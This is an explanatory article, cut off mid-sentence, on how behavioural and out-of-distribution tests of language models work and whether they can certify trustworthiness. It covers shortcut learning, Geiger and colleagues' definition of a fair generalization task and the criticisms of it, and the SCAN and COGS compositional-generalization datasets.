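# Fair Out-of-Distribution Tests for Language Models, and Whether Behavioural Tests Can Certify Trustworthiness

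## What test splits and behavioural tests measure

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce and classify language. Developers judge it mostly by testing it: they give it inputs whose right answers they know and report the share it answers correctly. The inputs may resemble the data the model learned from or deliberately differ from it. Both kinds of test are *behavioural*, meaning that they measure only the model's outputs for given inputs, not how it arrives at them. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for human language, disagree about how much such tests can establish, and above all about whether good results show that a system deserves trust.

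### Three even/odd models

In Stanford's *Behavioral Eval of NLU Models, Pt 2* (2023), a lecture on natural language understanding (NLU), the linguist Christopher Potts imagines a model that labels numbers written in words as even or odd. A tester who cannot see inside the model enters "four", "twenty one", "thirty two", "thirty six" and "sixty three", and it labels all five correctly. Potts then reveals that the model is a list of exactly those five inputs and their labels, with a default answer of "odd" for any other input, so it mislabels "twenty two" as odd.

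A second model gets "twenty two", "five", "eighty nine" and "fifty six" right. It splits its input at the spaces and looks up only the last word. Potts (2021), in *Causal abstractions of neural networks*, gives the full lookup table, which has entries for "one" to "nine" and again returns "odd" for everything else. "Sixteen" has no entry, so the model gets it wrong. A third model gets "sixteen" right as well, but Potts does not show how that one works. The tester can keep entering numbers, and each right answer rules out every candidate rule that would have got that number wrong, but some of the remaining rules still differ on numbers not yet tried.

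The two tables show that the first model is right on 53 of the numbers from 1 to 99 and the second on 86. The second model's 13 errors are the multiples of ten together with 12, 14, 16 and 18. It makes no mistakes on the 81 numbers whose last word is "one" to "nine", and it is right on five of the other 18. The same model therefore scores 100%, 87% or 28% depending on which numbers the tester picks. A tester who drew ten numbers at random from the whole range would see a perfect score a little less than one time in four.

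The repair is also small. A last-word table is right for every whole number with an ordinary English name if it labels "one", "three", "five", "seven", "nine", "eleven", "thirteen", "fifteen", "seventeen" and "nineteen" odd and every other word even. A behavioural test can distinguish this table from the broken one only if it includes a round number or one of the even teens.

Potts stresses that looking inside the system, not testing it, revealed each flaw. That is true of his story, although a tester who thought about English number words would probably have tried the teens before long. The harder problem is that passing tests doesn't show when to stop testing. A tester can try every number from 1 to 99, but not every sentence.

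### What a random split measures

Potts, in *Analysis methods in NLP*, describes the usual evaluation. Developers create a dataset from a single process, such as scraping one website or paying crowd workers to label sentences. They divide it into a training set and a test set, build the system on the training set, and use the test set only after the system is finished. If they divide the examples at random, the result is an *i.i.d. split*, short for "independent and identically distributed", meaning that training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution.

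A test set contains $n$ examples drawn from a distribution $p(x, y)$, where $x$ is an input and $y$ is its correct label. The held-out accuracy of a model $f$ is the fraction of these examples for which $f(x_i) = y_i$. It estimates the probability that $f$ gives the correct label on a new draw from $p$, within error bounds that shrink as $n$ grows. This estimate requires no assumption about how the model works, but it measures only average performance on data of the same kind.

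Linzen (2019) points out that average metrics respond mainly to frequent phenomena, which are often very simple. If only one example in fifty names a number that the second even/odd model gets wrong, its held-out accuracy will be about 98%, and that figure doesn't show that the errors all have one cause. In *Rethinking Testing of Machine Learned Models*, Greer (2022) objects that machine learning researchers mostly estimate how likely an error is against some reference distribution, even when they test for robustness, whereas software engineers have for decades put programs under stress conditions and looked for corner cases.

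In Stanford's *Behavioral Evaluation of NLU Models, Part 1* (2023), Potts calls the standard procedure very friendly to systems, because a single process produces both the training and test examples, which guarantees that they will look much alike. Developers then publish the test score as an estimate of how well the system generalizes, and readers take it as the accuracy they will get themselves. But users' inputs do not come from a single homogeneous process and need not resemble the dataset.

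### Shortcuts and systematic solutions

Many of the experiments on this problem use *natural language inference* (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise sentence entails a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open. Slides for an NLP course at Stanford (2023) give an example from MultiNLI, a large NLI dataset. The premise is "He turned and saw Jon sleeping in his half-tent", the hypothesis is "He saw Jon was asleep", and the right label is entailment. A model with 95% held-out accuracy will probably get this item right, but the slides raise the possibility that it reaches that accuracy by simple heuristics.

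Such heuristics exist in MultiNLI and in SNLI, an older dataset of the same type, because of the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues and Poliak and colleagues showed in 2018 that models can learn to make correct predictions from the hypothesis alone (cited in Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022, *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*). For instance, negation often signals the label "contradiction". A model that answers "contradiction" whenever it meets "not" has found a *shortcut*, an unintended rule that gives right answers on the usual test data but fails when the data change. It fails on the premise "The shop is closed" with the hypothesis "The shop is not open". A random split cannot expose this shortcut, because it spreads the crowd workers' habits evenly across the training and test data. Slides from Stanford (2025) describe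 the result as models that seem to learn the dataset and not the task.

A *systematic solution*, by contrast, is a general procedure that applies the intended rule to familiar parts in any combination. The idea goes back to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. For example, anyone who understands "Sandy loves the puppy" also understands "The puppy loves Sandy". Potts gives the example of a sentiment classifier that labels "They sell a mean apple pie" as positive but "She sells a mean apple pie" as negative. A systematic solution's label would not depend on the pronoun, which should make no difference. Among the number models, the repaired ten-word table is a lookup table like the others, but it is systematic because it covers every word that can end a number and doesn't use the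 rest of the input, which doesn't affect the answer.

A model's outputs alone may not show which of the two it has. A model can handle "The puppy loves Sandy" because it combines the parts or because that sentence was in its training data. A claim of *systematicity* is therefore partly a claim about the model's training. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) argues that nobody can judge whether a model recombines component parts systematically without a clear account of those parts and the contexts in which they appeared during training.

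### How a test can depart from the training data

Since a random split lets shortcuts through, researchers build *out-of-distribution* tests, whose examples come, by design or by circumstance, from a different distribution than the training data. The differences can be of several sorts. Hupkes and colleagues start from the identity

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

in which $p(x)$ describes which inputs occur and $p(y \mid x)$ describes which label goes with a given input. Either factor can change between training and test.

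If only $p(x)$ changes, the shift is a *covariate shift*. The task stays the same but the inputs are new. Most tests in the literature aim for this kind of shift. The experimenter may hold out words or structures. Suppose the training data contain "seven" only by itself, and contain other units after "sixty". Then "sixty seven" tests *lexical generalization*, the handling of a known word in a known structure where the model has not seen that word. If "two hundred" and "sixteen" occur in training but no hundred ever has a teen after it, "two hundred and sixteen" tests *structural generalization*, the handling of a new combination of structures. The experimenter can also split by length, as Raunak and colleagues did when they put the longer sentences of translation corpora in the test set. Other shifts occur naturally. Ryu and colleagues, and Tan and colleagues, examined how classifiers of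 product reviews perform on newly launched products, and Lazaridou and colleagues tested language models on text from a different period than their training text.

Hupkes and colleagues use the term *label shift* for cases where the inputs stay the same but the labelling rule, $p(y \mid x)$, changes. Their example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. A model trained on software reviews and then given mascara reviews gets no signal that the rule has changed, and it is unclear what answer would count as good generalization. Researchers therefore usually remove the conflict, for instance by adding the product type to the input, which turns the label shift into a covariate shift. In a *full shift*, both the inputs and the labelling rule change, as can happen when a translation system is applied to a new pair of languages.

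The type of shift is one of five axes in GenBench, a taxonomy that Hupkes and colleagues propose. The other four record why the test was run, what kind of generalisation it tests, where the difference in the data came from, and between which stages of the model's development that difference lies. Many current models are first trained on a large body of general text (*pretraining*), and some are then trained further on data for a particular task (*fine-tuning*), so "the training data" can refer to either dataset or both.

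| Axis | What it records | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | the purpose of the test | practical, cognitive, intrinsic, fairness |
| Generalization type | what should carry over | compositional, structural, across tasks, across languages, across domains, robustness |
| Shift type | which part of p(x, y) changes | covariate, label, full, assumed, multiple |
| Shift source | origin of the difference | naturally occurring, artificial split of natural data, one generated side, fully generated |
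| Shift locus | stages between which the data differ | training and test, fine-tuning and its test, pretraining and training, pretraining and test, multiple |

"Intrinsic" tests check whether the model learned the task in the intended way, and "cognitive" tests compare the model with people or use it to study people. "Fairness" on the first axis means fairness towards groups of people, not whether a test is fair to a model. "Structural" on the second axis covers only grammatical form, while the recombination of known parts into new meanings, as in the number examples above, is classed as "compositional".

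Hupkes and colleagues applied the scheme to 619 experiments from 449 papers, and the published version, *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (2023), covers more than 700 experiments. They included only papers from one archive with some form of "generalize" in the title or abstract, so they missed work that uses other words. In this sample, an experiment's design often doesn't match its purpose. More than a fifth of the experiments with a practical motivation used artificially split or wholly generated data, and Hupkes and colleagues question how much such experiments can show about models in practical use.

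The "assumed" shift category contains experiments in which researchers claim to test generalization without checking how the test data relate to the training data, so nobody has shown that these tests are out-of-distribution. The category's share rose over the five years that the review tracks. Hupkes and colleagues suspect that the main cause is the growth of training corpora, which are now very large and often secret.

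### What people use a score to claim

The most modest use of a test score is to estimate how often, on average, a model will err on more data like the test data. An i.i.d. split directly supports that estimate, even if the model relies on a shortcut. The second even/odd model, for example, does get 87% of the numbers from 1 to 99 right.

A stronger claim is that the model has a general rule. Held-out accuracy is weak evidence for this, because the intended rule and the shortcut agree on most of the data. An out-of-distribution test provides better evidence if the two rules give different answers on its examples. Even then, a pass eliminates only the rules that would have failed, and a failure can also be misread. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warns that NLP researchers, often in reaction to hype, present results in ways that play down the field's successes, and that this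 has led to false or misleading claims about what the best systems cannot do. Raji, Bender and colleagues criticize the opposite error, which is to treat a few influential benchmarks as measures of progress towards general ability. They call this a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people take it to measure.

The strongest claim is that a system is trustworthy in use, meaning that it will behave acceptably for the people who rely on it, on inputs nobody has tried. In Stanford's *Analysis Methods for NLU, Part 1* (2023), Potts accepts that behavioural tests can show that a model has a harmful social bias or is unsafe in some context, but he denies that they alone can show that it is free of bias, safe, or fit for a given use. He looks to an analysis of the model's internal mechanisms for those guarantees. In *Model Analysis and Interpretability*, a guest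 lecture that adapts the same course, Huang (2025) says that people will not trust a model unless the solution it has found is systematic.

Huang's condition is too strict as a general condition, because a clerk whose forms contain only numbers ending in "one" to "nine" can rely completely on the second even/odd model, although that model has no general rule. The condition is also too weak, because a model may apply a rule with perfect consistency even though its users would reject the rule if they knew it. The condition is most plausible for open-ended use, where no one can list the inputs in advance and past successes cover only a small fraction of the inputs that may come up.

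Failure and success therefore raise separate questions. When a model fails a hard test, the question is whether the test was fair, meaning that the training data are enough to determine the generalization it requires. A model that treats words as indivisible units and was never trained on the word "sixteen" has no basis for working out that sixteen is even, so its error on that word reveals little about its capacity to learn. When a model passes a fair test, the question is whether the result supports a claim about its average performance, the rule it follows, or the trust that people may place in it.

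## The formal definition of a fair test and the case against it

Someone asked to continue the sequence 3, 5, 7 can reasonably answer 9, if they read it as consecutive odd numbers, or 11, if they read it as consecutive primes. Potts gives this example in the Stanford lecture that contains the even/odd models, and remarks that a questioner who was secretly thinking of primes has no right to scold someone for answering 9.

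He adds an example from logic. A learner finds out how an unknown connective combines two statements, p and q, in two of the four possible cases, and has to work out the other two.

| p | q | Does the learner know this row? | "if p then q" | "p or q" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | yes | true | true |
| false | true | yes | true | true |
| true | false | no | false | true |
| false | false | no | true | false |

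Both connectives fit the two known rows, but they have opposite values in each missing row, so either missing row would separate them. One extra row is enough only if the learner already knows that the answer is one of these two connectives. Of the sixteen truth functions of two statements, four fit the known rows: the two in the table, the function that is always true, and the function that repeats q. A learner who considers all sixteen possible needs both missing rows. The amount of data needed therefore depends on what the learner assumes at the start, and most disputes about fairness are about those assumptions.

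Potts wants tests to be fair so that researchers don't blame a model for an error that any learner might have made given the same data. That mistake is tempting because a finding that a type of model cannot learn negation attracts attention, whereas a gap in the training data often means only that somebody has to collect more examples.

### Composition trees and a learner that memorizes

Geiger, Cases, Karttunen and Potts (2019) turned this idea into a formal definition in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. They start from problems that a program can solve by working up a tree. To evaluate (2 + 3) × 4, for instance, the program adds 2 and 3, then multiplies the result by 4.

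A *composition tree* has three components. The ordered tree $T$ fixes what combines with what. A map $Dom$ gives each node $a$ the set $Dom(a)$ of values that it can take. A map $Func$ gives each node above the leaves a function

$$Func(a) : Dom(c_1) \times \cdots \times Dom(c_m) \to Dom(a)$$

where $c_1, \dots, c_m$ are the node's children from left to right. An input fills the leaves, each function computes its node's value from the values directly below it, and the value at the root is the answer. In this way the whole tree computes a function $F$ from inputs to answers.

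Geiger and colleagues then describe a deliberately simple *baseline learner*. It receives the tree $T$ and a set of training examples with a label at every node. For each function in the tree, it keeps a lookup table that records every combination of inputs seen in training and the labelled output. On a new example, it works up from the leaves, looking up the value at each node. If a table has no entry for the inputs, the learner gives no answer. Like the faulty even/odd models, it consists entirely of lookup tables, but because it has one for each step, it can process examples that never appeared as a whole in training.

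A training set is *fair* with respect to $F$ if the baseline learner acquires $F$ perfectly from it. The learner is certain to do so if, for every node $a$ above the leaves and every combination of inputs $i$ that $Func(a)$ can receive, the training set contains at least one example in which $Func(a)$ receives $i$.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the condition with eight sentences of propositional logic. In each sentence, the conditional ⇒ connects a truth value on the left to an operator applied to a second truth value on the right. The operator is either ¬, which reverses the truth value, or ε, which leaves it unchanged. The conditional is false only if its left side is true and its right side is false.

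| Sentence | Used for | Value of the right side | Pair that ⇒ receives | Value of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T ⇒ εF | training | F | (T, F) | F |
| T ⇒ ¬F | training | T | (T, T) | T |
| F ⇒ ¬T | training | F | (F, F) | T |
| F ⇒ εT | training | T | (F, T) | T |
| T ⇒ ¬T | test | F | (T, F) | F |
| T ⇒ εT | test | T | (T, T) | T |
| F ⇒ ¬F | test | T | (F, T) | T |
| F ⇒ εF | test | F | (F, F) | T |

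In the four training sentences, ⇒ receives all four pairs of truth values, and each of the two operators receives both T and F, so the condition holds. To evaluate the test sentence T ⇒ ¬T, the baseline learner first looks up the value of ¬T, which appeared in F ⇒ ¬T, and gets F. It then looks up the value of ⇒ for the pair (T, F), which appeared in T ⇒ εF, and correctly outputs F. Half of the sentences are enough because ⇒ receives only a truth value from its right side, however that value was computed.

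The example also shows why the labels inside the tree matter. Suppose a learner knows what ⇒ means but gets only the value of each whole sentence. The training sentences F ⇒ ¬T and F ⇒ εT are true whatever is to the right of the arrow, so the learner can infer nothing from them about ¬T or εT. It could conclude that ¬ always yields T and ε always yields F, which fits all four training sentences but is wrong on two of the four test sentences, T ⇒ ¬T and T ⇒ εT. If the right side were also labelled, the learner would know that ¬T is F and εT is T.

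A fair test can be easy. Training on all eight sentences satisfies the condition but leaves nothing to generalize. The condition only ensures that a hard test is possible to pass, and the tester has to design the hard test separately. Geiger and colleagues found that some earlier tests did not meet the condition. Bowman (2013) had kept entire patterns of inference out of the training data. Veldhoen and Zuidema (2018) had trained a network on data that contained no examples of De Morgan's laws for quantifiers, by which "not all dogs bark" is equivalent to "some dogs do not bark", and then tested whether it recognized them.

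### The experiment on natural language inference

Geiger and colleagues generated sentences from a small grammar to test neural networks on a task that was both hard and fair. The grammar has four quantifiers ("every", "not every", "some" and "no"), an optional negation, and 100 words each for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. For example, the premise "every tall kid happily kicks every rock" entails the hypothesis "no tall kid does not kick some large rock". The dataset used artificial tokens in place of English words. It treated any two different nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs as unrelated in meaning, so nearly all the difficulty came from how quantifiers and negations interact.

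The composition tree for this task aligns the premise with the hypothesis and combines them piece by piece. It passes up one of seven relations between meanings, which include equivalence, entailment in either direction, and independence. For example, because every dog is an animal, the quantifier pair every/some gives the result that "every animal" entails "some dog". Swapping the quantifiers, to give "some animal" and "every dog", reverses the entailment. A fair training set must contain each quantifier pair with each relation that it can receive.

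The tree defines more than $10^{26}$ different examples, but each function in it has few possible inputs, so 500,000 training examples were enough for the baseline learner to learn the task perfectly. The test set contained 10,000 further examples, with equal numbers of entailment, contradiction and neutral pairs.

Geiger and colleagues trained six kinds of network, four of them standard designs of the time. The other two, CompTreeNN and CompTreeNTN, had the aligned tree built into their structure. Each network had to predict the relation between the two sentences and the relations between 11 pairs of smaller phrases, because the training set is fair only if it includes the labels inside the tree. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

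| Network | How it combines words | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBoW | averages the word vectors of each sentence | 88.0% | 54.0% |
| TreeNN | combines each sentence along its own parse tree | 67.0% | 53.7% |
| LSTM encoder | reads each sentence word by word into one vector | 98.4% | 52.5% |
| Attention LSTM | reads word by word and can link words across the two sentences | 73.7% | 47.3% |
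| CompTreeNN | combines both sentences along one aligned tree | 99.7% | 80.2% |
| CompTreeNTN | the same, with a richer combining function | 99.9% | 90.3% |

Blind guessing would score 33%, but a simple rule that counts negative expressions would score 67%, which makes it a better baseline. Under the grammar, a premise and a hypothesis that contradict each other always contain an odd number of negative expressions between them, and in an entailment the number is always even. The rule answers "contradiction" for odd and "entailment" for even, and never answers "neutral". All four standard networks averaged below 67%.

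The LSTM encoder is the clearest case of failed generalization, because it got 98% of the training examples right but barely half of the test examples. The results for TreeNN and the attention LSTM are harder to interpret, since those models didn't fit the training data well either. Geiger and colleagues blame the architecture. CBoW, TreeNN and the LSTM encoder compress each sentence into a single vector before comparing the two sentences, whereas the task requires a comparison at every step. Doubling the length of the word vectors made almost no difference.

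When Geiger and colleagues withheld the labels for the smaller phrases, all six networks, including CompTreeNTN, failed the hard version of the task. The researchers expected this, because the task is unfair by the definition without those labels. They also ran progressively easier versions by adding redundant information about the test examples to the training set. In the easiest version, which comes close to memorization, the two networks with the built-in tree reached a perfect score with or without the phrase labels.

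All six networks were small, and they were trained on this dataset alone because the artificial vocabulary ruled out pretrained word vectors. The scores show what 2019 architectures could do under these conditions and don't apply to large pretrained models.

### Fair for which learner, and on which tree?

The baseline learner is given the tree, and so, in effect, were the two networks that did well. The standard networks had to learn which parts of the sentences belong together. The experiment therefore shows that a learner given the tree could succeed on these data, but not that the data were sufficient for a learner without it. Geiger and colleagues blame the architecture, which amounts to claiming that the standard networks lacked a helpful assumption.

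Researchers call such built-in assumptions an *inductive bias*. Slides by the linguist Najoung Kim (2022) show how it can change a learner's interpretation of a sentence. Three learners come across "The crog kicked the victim", in which "crog" is a familiar word in an unfamiliar position. A compositional learner concludes that the crog did the kicking. Another has attached one fixed meaning to any sentence containing "crog" and gives that meaning again. A third picks whoever did the kicking most often in its earlier examples. All three can be right about every training sentence. Kim describes a method from psychology in which the experimenter deliberately provides data that fit several rules and observes which rule the learner picks. Such a test is unfair by the 2019 definition, but it usefully measures the learner's inductive bias, as long as nobody reports the result as an inability to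 learn.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) concludes that many neural architectures can handle known words in new positions, but that new sentence structures require a parser with knowledge of sentence structure built in. If that is right, the same training set can be sufficient for the parser and insufficient for a general-purpose network, which again means that sufficiency depends on the learner.

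A tester also has to know the composition tree, and a single function can have several. The test item "sixty seven" is again an example, for an even/odd model trained on "seven" only by itself and on "sixty" only with other units, as in "sixty one". One tree first converts the unit word into "odd" or "even" and then combines that label with the tens word. The baseline learner learns from "seven" that seven is odd and from "sixty one" that "sixty" followed by something odd is odd, so the test is fair on this tree. Another tree first adds 60 and 7 and then determines whether 67 is odd. The training data never combine 60 with 7, so the test is unfair on this tree. Both trees give the same answer for every number, and the tester chooses between them by deciding which labels to supply at the intermediate steps.

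The choice is harder with real sentences. Kim notes that what counts as compositional generalization depends on which theory of language one assumes, and linguists have several. They disagree, for instance, on whether "on a mat" attaches to "cat" or to "a cat".

The values that pass up the tree may also be unlimited in number. The 2019 inference task had only seven relations, so a dataset could cover them all. In Kim and Linzen's *COGS* (2020), a dataset central to much of the later dispute, the values are logical formulas, which a model must produce from English sentences. One test uses the noun "hedgehog" as an object, although it appears only as a subject in training. Another puts phrases like "on the plate" in subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned", although in training they modify only objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type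 Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, read the 2019 definition as allowing the hedgehog test, because all simple noun phrases have formulas of the same form, and as forbidding the pizza test, because a modified noun phrase has a formula of a different form.

This reading is sensible but looser than the definition, which requires training to cover every possible input, not just every form of input. In training, the function for objects never received the formula for "the hedgehog". Taken literally, the definition would make almost every test with new sentences unfair, because no finite training set can contain every phrase in every position. The hedgehog test is fair only if the values in the tree are patterns with an open slot for the noun. Judging whether a language test is fair therefore requires first deciding which differences between phrases matter.

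### Whether the condition is necessary

Moisio and colleagues also object that Geiger and colleagues are unclear about whether their condition is sufficient or necessary. Geiger and colleagues call it "sufficient for fairness" in the heading of the definition, but soon afterwards they call it a "minimal requirement", which would make it necessary. Moisio and colleagues accept that it is sufficient but deny that it is necessary, because then nobody could expect a model to handle a structure in a position where it never appeared in training.

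Much of the confusion comes from not specifying the learner. The condition is both sufficient and necessary for the baseline learner, which cannot guess and so fails wherever its tables have a gap. For other learners it is neither. It is not sufficient because the standard networks of 2019 failed even though it held, and it is not necessary because the tree networks got a perfect score on the easiest version of the task without the labels it requires.

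Geiger and colleagues, however, want to use the definition to detect "a data limitation that no model could overcome", and a gap in the baseline learner's tables doesn't establish that. Dropping all assumptions about the learner wouldn't help either. For any finite set of examples, some rule is right on all of them and wrong on everything else, so no test of generalization would be fair. The baseline learner is one reasonable choice between these extremes, but there is no special reason to prefer it to others.

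The strict view still has defenders. According to Moisio and colleagues, Jabbar and colleagues (2025) treat the condition as a requirement, call the difference between hedgehog-type and pizza-type tests "fundamental", and argue that the pizza test is not well-posed. Their case rests on three findings. First, a test with a familiar word in a new position becomes harder if the experimenter removes the similarities between that word's contexts and those of other words in its class. Second, the pizza test becomes easier if some of its sentences are added to the training set. Third, pretrained language models, whose pretraining data already contain modified subjects, pass the pizza test easily.

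Moisio and colleagues reply that these findings show only that the particular structural tests were harder than the particular lexical ones. They also give a counterexample. When they added other kinds of noun phrase to the training data, a small network's accuracy on the pizza test rose from about 2% to 92%, even though the training data still contained no modified subjects of the tested kind. This is strong evidence that the condition isn't necessary for a network to succeed.

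It is weaker evidence against Jabbar and colleagues' complaint about the original dataset. Their finding about word contexts suggests that learners extend a rule to a new case when the data contain evidence that the case belongs to a familiar class. Moisio and colleagues explain their result similarly. A learner that has seen many kinds of noun phrase as both subjects and objects has reason to treat all noun phrases alike, but one that has seen few kinds, one of them only in objects, could just as well conclude that this kind belongs only there. On this view, data can support a generalization to varying degrees, so any line between well-posed and ill-posed tests will be somewhat arbitrary. Wu and colleagues (2023) recognized that the pizza test is unfair by the 2019 definition but tentatively suggested that it is still a reasonable test.

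Whether the strict condition is useful also depends on the purpose of the test. A researcher who wants to attribute a failure to an architecture needs to rule out gaps in the data, and the strict condition helps with that even if it excludes some tests that a good learner could pass. Someone deciding whether to rely on a finished system doesn't need to rule out those gaps. If the system misreads "The pizza in the oven burned", its users get a wrong answer whether or not the training data determined the right one.

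### People and animals as the standard of comparison

Moisio and colleagues defend the expectation of structural generalization by pointing to human comprehension. They give an example sentence with a 32-word subject, which describes the fact that a hedgehog ate most of a cake and went to sleep in a burrow she had dug with great effort. The sentence ends by saying that this fact "impressed Noah". Few readers will have met exactly this structure as a subject before, but most will understand it.

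The example is less decisive than it seems, because an adult reader has read many sentences that begin with "The fact that" and many clauses about eating, sleeping and digging. The sentence as a whole is new, but so were the test sentences in the eight-sentence example, and that test was fair. A proper parallel to the pizza test would need people who have seen a kind of phrase in only one position and then have to handle it in another.

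Kim and Smolensky (2024) ran an experiment of that kind in *Structural Generalization of Modification in Adult Learners of an Artificial Language*. They taught adult English speakers an artificial language in which modifiers occurred in only one syntactic position, then tested whether the learners would use modifiers in other positions. The learners showed a bias towards doing so, even where their knowledge of English made the resulting structures look implausible. So people do tend to generalize as the pizza test demands, from data that are insufficient by the strict definition. But these adults already spoke a language with modifiers, so the experiment can't show what a learner without any language would do.

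Potts himself gives a further case against a strict reading in the Stanford lecture, a task called relational match-to-sample. The experimenter shows two red squares, then offers a choice between a pair of identical shapes and a pair of different ones. People choose the identical pair, or the different pair if the sample shapes differ. The task is unfair in his sense because nothing in the sample indicates that the participant should match the relation between the shapes rather than, say, their colour. Yet according to Potts, very young children, crows and some non-human primates solve it with little or no training. He calls this a puzzle about biological cognition. He still advises giving models fair tasks, while remembering that people sometimes expect a solution that the data don't support.

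The animal evidence is more mixed than a short lecture can convey. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) reports that studies of same/different reasoning reach widely varying conclusions. It favours the view that infants and animals succeed to varying degrees, depending on the species and the task. A creature's success on one version of the task therefore doesn't establish that it has the general concept of sameness, just as five right answers did not establish that Potts's first model knew which numbers are even.

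Whether these tasks are unfair to people and crows depends on what counts as their training data. Evolution fits badly into that category, because a formal training set consists of labelled inputs, and an individual animal receives no labelled examples from natural selection. An animal inherits a nervous system that learns some rules more readily than others. Under the 2019 definition, this predisposition belongs with the learner's assumptions, as does the tree that the baseline learner is given. A crow may then succeed at an unfair task because its assumptions happen to suit the task.

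Earlier experience is a better candidate. A child in a matching experiment has already handled many pairs of like and unlike things, and other people may have called them "the same" or "different". The participants in Kim and Smolensky's experiment had encountered English modifiers in every position throughout their lives. If this experience counts, the training set is far larger than what the experimenter provided, and a task that looked unfair may be fair. But nobody can verify this using the formal condition, because nobody has a list of what a child or an adult has encountered.

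A large amount of earlier experience is not enough by itself either. Lake and Baroni (2023) used meta-learning, a method in which a network practises on many small tasks so that it learns new ones better. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) reports that their network scored above 99% on COGS tests of the hedgehog type and 0% on the structural ones.

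A person and a network trained from scratch have thus rarely learned from the same data. Human success on such a task shows that the task has an answer people agree on and that some learner, given its earlier experience, can find it, but not that the network was given enough data. A pretrained language model is closer to the person because it has also seen many earlier examples. Jabbar and colleagues could explain their pretrained models' success by pointing to those examples, but when the pretraining text is secret, a tester cannot check whether it contains what the test requires.

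## Experiments with controlled training data

Researchers who want to know exactly what a model has learned from can generate its training data themselves. They write a small grammar that produces inputs with their right answers, and withhold one combination from training. They then train a model from scratch on these data alone and test it on the withheld combination. A second test, on an i.i.d. split, checks whether the model has learned the task at all. If it does well on the second test but badly on the withheld combination, the researchers can change the training data, train a new model and see whether the gap closes.

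### SCAN and COGS

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, one of the most widely used datasets of this kind, in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). It pairs short English commands with the sequences of actions that carry them out. In its "jump" split, the training data contain "walk", "run" and "look" in many different commands but "jump" only by itself, and the test set contains all the longer commands with "jump". COGS is a similar dataset whose outputs are logical formulas.

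| Dataset | Training item | Test item |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN | "jump" → `JUMP` | "jump thrice" → `JUMP JUMP JUMP` |
| COGS | "A hedgehog ate the cake" → a formula containing `hedgehog(x_1)` and `eat.agent(x_2, x_1)` | "The baby liked the hedgehog" → `*baby(x_1); *hedgehog(x_4); like.agent(x_2, x_1) AND like.theme(x_2, x_4)` |

The numbers in the COGS formulas are word positions, counted from zero, and an asterisk marks a noun with "the". The test formula means that word 1 is a particular baby, word 4 is a particular hedgehog, and word 2 is a liking event in which the baby is the agent (the one who likes) and the hedgehog is the theme (what is liked). In the training sentence the hedgehog is the agent, so the network has never been trained to output it as a theme.

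Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), these networks were almost perfect on a random split of SCAN but did very poorly on the "jump" split, and Lake and Baroni concluded that they are not systematic. In *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (2019), Dessì and Baroni tried convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together. These did better, but their errors followed no pattern. A network that had learned the rule "X twice means X and X" should be able to apply it to any verb.

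Success on SCAN is also hard to interpret. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a reply to Lake and Baroni by Bastings and colleagues, argues that the dataset does not necessarily test for strong generalization. The actions in a SCAN output depend very little on one another, so a simple model can do well without combining meanings in any interesting way.

COGS covers more of English. Its training set has 24,155 examples, and its generalization set has 1,000 examples for each of 21 withheld cases. Kim and Linzen trained a Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, and two LSTMs, which are recurrent networks. All three scored between 96% and 99% on the i.i.d. test. On the generalization set, the Transformer averaged 35% and the LSTMs 32% and 16%. These scores had a standard deviation of six to eight points across runs that differed only in the random seed, which sets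 the starting parameters and the order of the examples.

In the lexical cases, the training set often contains only one sentence with the critical word, such as "hedgehog". Raising that number to 100 improved all three networks, but making the Transformer five times larger did not help. Csordás and colleagues (2021) later raised a Transformer's generalization score from 35% to 81%, mainly by changing how it encodes positions and how long it trains. The remaining gap lies mostly in the structural cases. Since 18 of the 21 cases are lexical, a model that solved only those would score 86%. Yao and Koller dismiss lexical generalization as "smart template filling" in *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022) and consider the structural cases the more thorough test.

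### Measuring how much a split withholds

Holding out one verb or one position is a somewhat arbitrary choice. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, proposed a measure that applies to any split of a rule-generated dataset. They call the individual rules *atoms* and the combinations of rules *compounds*, and they consider a split good if the atoms are about equally frequent in training and test but the compounds are as different as possible. In their example, the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test questions are "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". The test questions reuse the same parts but swap the verbs between the two forms of question.

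The measure rests on the Chernoff coefficient, which expresses how much two distributions overlap:

$$C_\alpha(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of item $k$ in the training set and $q_k$ is its share in the test set. The coefficient is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they share no items. *Atom divergence* is $1 - C_{0.5}$, computed on the atoms, and *compound divergence* is $1 - C_{0.1}$, computed on the compounds. The low exponent of 0.1 makes compound divergence depend much more on whether a compound occurs in training than on how often.

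A small example shows the effect. It has four compounds, two possible training sets and one test set.

| Compound | Training set A | Training set B | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directed …? | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Did … produce …? | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Who produced …? | 5% | 0% | 45% |
| Did … direct …? | 5% | 0% | 45% |

Each verb and each form of question makes up half of every column, so the atom divergence is 0 for both training sets. The compound divergence for set A is

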